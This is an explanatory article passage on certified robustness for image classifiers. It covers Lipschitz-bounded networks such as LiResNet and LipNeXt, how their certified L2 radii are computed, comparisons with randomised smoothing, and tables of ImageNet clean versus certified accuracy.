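The *Lipschitz constant* of a network is the largest distance its output can move per unit of change in its input. If the constant is 1, an L2 change of 0.3 to the image moves the list of class scores by an L2 distance of at most 0.3. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, give the resulting certificate. If the winner leads the runner-up by $M$, the prediction is safe within an L2 radius of

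$$R = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The smallest change to the output that closes a lead of $M$ lowers the winner's score by $M/2$ and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. This moves the output by $M/\sqrt{2}$, so scores of 3 and 2 give a radius of 0.71. A single ordinary forward pass produces both the prediction and its certificate.

Bounding the network's Lipschitz constant tightly is the difficult part. The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound, but it can greatly overstate the constant of the whole network. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, yet together they leave the input unchanged and have a constant of 1. IBP bounds are loose for a similar reason, because bounding each layer separately doesn't account for cancellation between layers.

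Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem because they only rotate or reflect their input, which preserves every distance, so a stack of them has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. They also keep gradients from shrinking as they pass back through the layers. ReLU sets negative values to zero and so loses part of the signal, so these networks use other activation functions, such as one that sorts pairs of values.

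Requiring the last layer's weight vectors to be orthogonal causes a problem on datasets with many classes, because improving one class means turning the vectors of all the others. Singla and colleagues dropped this requirement and fixed only the vectors' lengths. The certified radius is then the smallest value, over all rival classes, of the predicted class's lead divided by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, this raised both clean accuracy and certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by almost five percentage points.

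LiResNet (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach to ImageNet. It estimates the constant of each block of layers by *power iteration*, which repeatedly applies a matrix to find the direction that the matrix stretches most. Training then penalises the product of these constants. Power iteration approaches the true value from below, so the estimate can support a certificate only after it has converged.

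### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, redesigned these networks so that they could be much larger. Each block works as follows:

1. Add a learned number to each pixel position, so that the network can tell positions apart.
2. Combine the channels at every pixel with an orthogonal matrix.
3. Shift some of the channels by one pixel to the left, right, top or bottom.
4. Reverse the first matrix and apply a second orthogonal one.
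5. Replace some of the channels by their absolute values.

None of these steps can increase the distance between two images. The shifts replace the usual convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels by weighted sums. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution acting on one channel, with the image's opposite edges joined, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign.

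They also found a fast way to keep the matrices orthogonal. Each training step multiplies a matrix by a small rotation. Computing a rotation exactly is slow, but for small steps the first few terms of a series are enough. After each epoch, the method replaces every matrix by the nearest orthogonal one, which removes the accumulated error.

The table compares ImageNet results, listing clean accuracy and then certified accuracy for each. BRONet, which Lai and colleagues published in 2025, builds orthogonal convolutions with a slower method, and LiResNet++ is a 2024 successor to LiResNet. Some versions were also trained on images from a generative model.

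| Network | Parameters | Artificial images | L2 radius 36/255 | L2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | Yes | 49.0% / 38.3% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

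Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius. At radius 1, the larger LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 8 points higher than LiResNet's and its clean accuracy is more than twice as high, but it has about 39 times as many parameters. At radius 36/255, its certified accuracy is only half a point higher than that of BRONet with artificial images, but its clean accuracy is almost 5 points higher.

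Hu and colleagues emphasise that LipNeXt keeps improving with size, though the last doubling added only about one point on each measure. In a smaller test with 400 classes, making the network four times wider raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making it four times deeper, from 32 to 128 layers, added just 0.6 points.

LipNeXt's 2-billion-parameter network takes 17.8 minutes per training epoch on eight H100 GPUs, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet and 5.3 for LiResNet. The increase is small for such a large network, partly because LipNeXt trains reliably in 16-bit precision. But rounded matrices are not exactly orthogonal, so a strict certificate would have to account for rounding error. Doing so could lower certified accuracy, as it did in Murray's 32-bit tests.

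These L2 radii are small for pictures of this size. At a radius of 36/255, an attacker can change 1,296 pixel values by one brightness step (1/255) each, which is less than 1% of the values in a 224 by 224 picture. At a radius of 1, the attacker can change 43% of the values by one step. Changing all of them by one step takes a radius of 1.52, so neither certificate covers the L-infinity change of 1/255 that IBP certifies on smaller pictures.

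### Sampled L2 certificates

Gaussian smoothing is commonly tested at radius 1. Ghiasi and colleagues measured an average radius of 1.04 on ImageNet at their highest noise level, but this average cannot be compared with LipNeXt's 22.4%, which is a certified accuracy.

To certify a radius of 1 with randomised smoothing, the top class needs a true vote share of 97.7% when the noise level $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 84.1% when it is 1, if all the other votes are counted for a single rival class. Randomised smoothing takes tens of thousands of passes to certify each image, while LipNeXt needs one pass through a much larger network.

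*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports better certified accuracy than standard smoothing on ImageNet. The method is up to 494 times faster on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi. But its confidence bound does not cover the error of its linear approximation, so the radii are not guaranteed for the network itself.

That error could be large, because the approximation is reasonable for small noise but smoothing uses much larger noise. The reported accuracies are therefore not comparable with those from certificates that account for the network's actual votes.

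### What a certified point costs in clean accuracy

One can measure the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy by dividing the clean accuracy lost by the certified accuracy gained. In the table, the baseline for IBP is the same network with ordinary training, and the baseline for the Lipschitz networks is an unprotected ResNet-50 with about 76% accuracy.

| Method and data | Threat model | Clean accuracy lost | Certified accuracy | Points lost per certified point |
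|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, downscaled ImageNet | L-infinity, 1/255 | 35.2 points | 6.13% | 5.7 |
| LiResNet, ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | about 30 points | 35.0% | 0.9 |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | about 19 points | 41.2% | 0.5 |
| LiResNet, ImageNet | L2, 1 | about 57 points | 14.2% | 4.0 |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | L2, 1 | about 35 points | 22.4% | 1.6 |

The ratios are useful for comparing methods at the same radius under the same norm. They do not show that L2 certificates lose less accuracy than L-infinity ones, since the threat models and image sizes differ. The ratios also depend on the reference network, since an unprotected network with 2 billion parameters could be more accurate than a ResNet-50. The published ImageNet curves for splitting noise show the trade-off but do not give exact figures for such a ratio.

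A user who has already chosen a method can still trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy by changing its settings. On Tiny ImageNet, moving between the two retuned SABR settings loses about 1.0 point of clean accuracy for each point of certified accuracy gained. The loss is similar for CROWN-IBP and about 2.6 points for plain IBP. Repeating a training run can change an accuracy by about half a point, so the plain IBP figure is uncertain, and MTL-IBP's two settings are too close together to give a meaningful figure.
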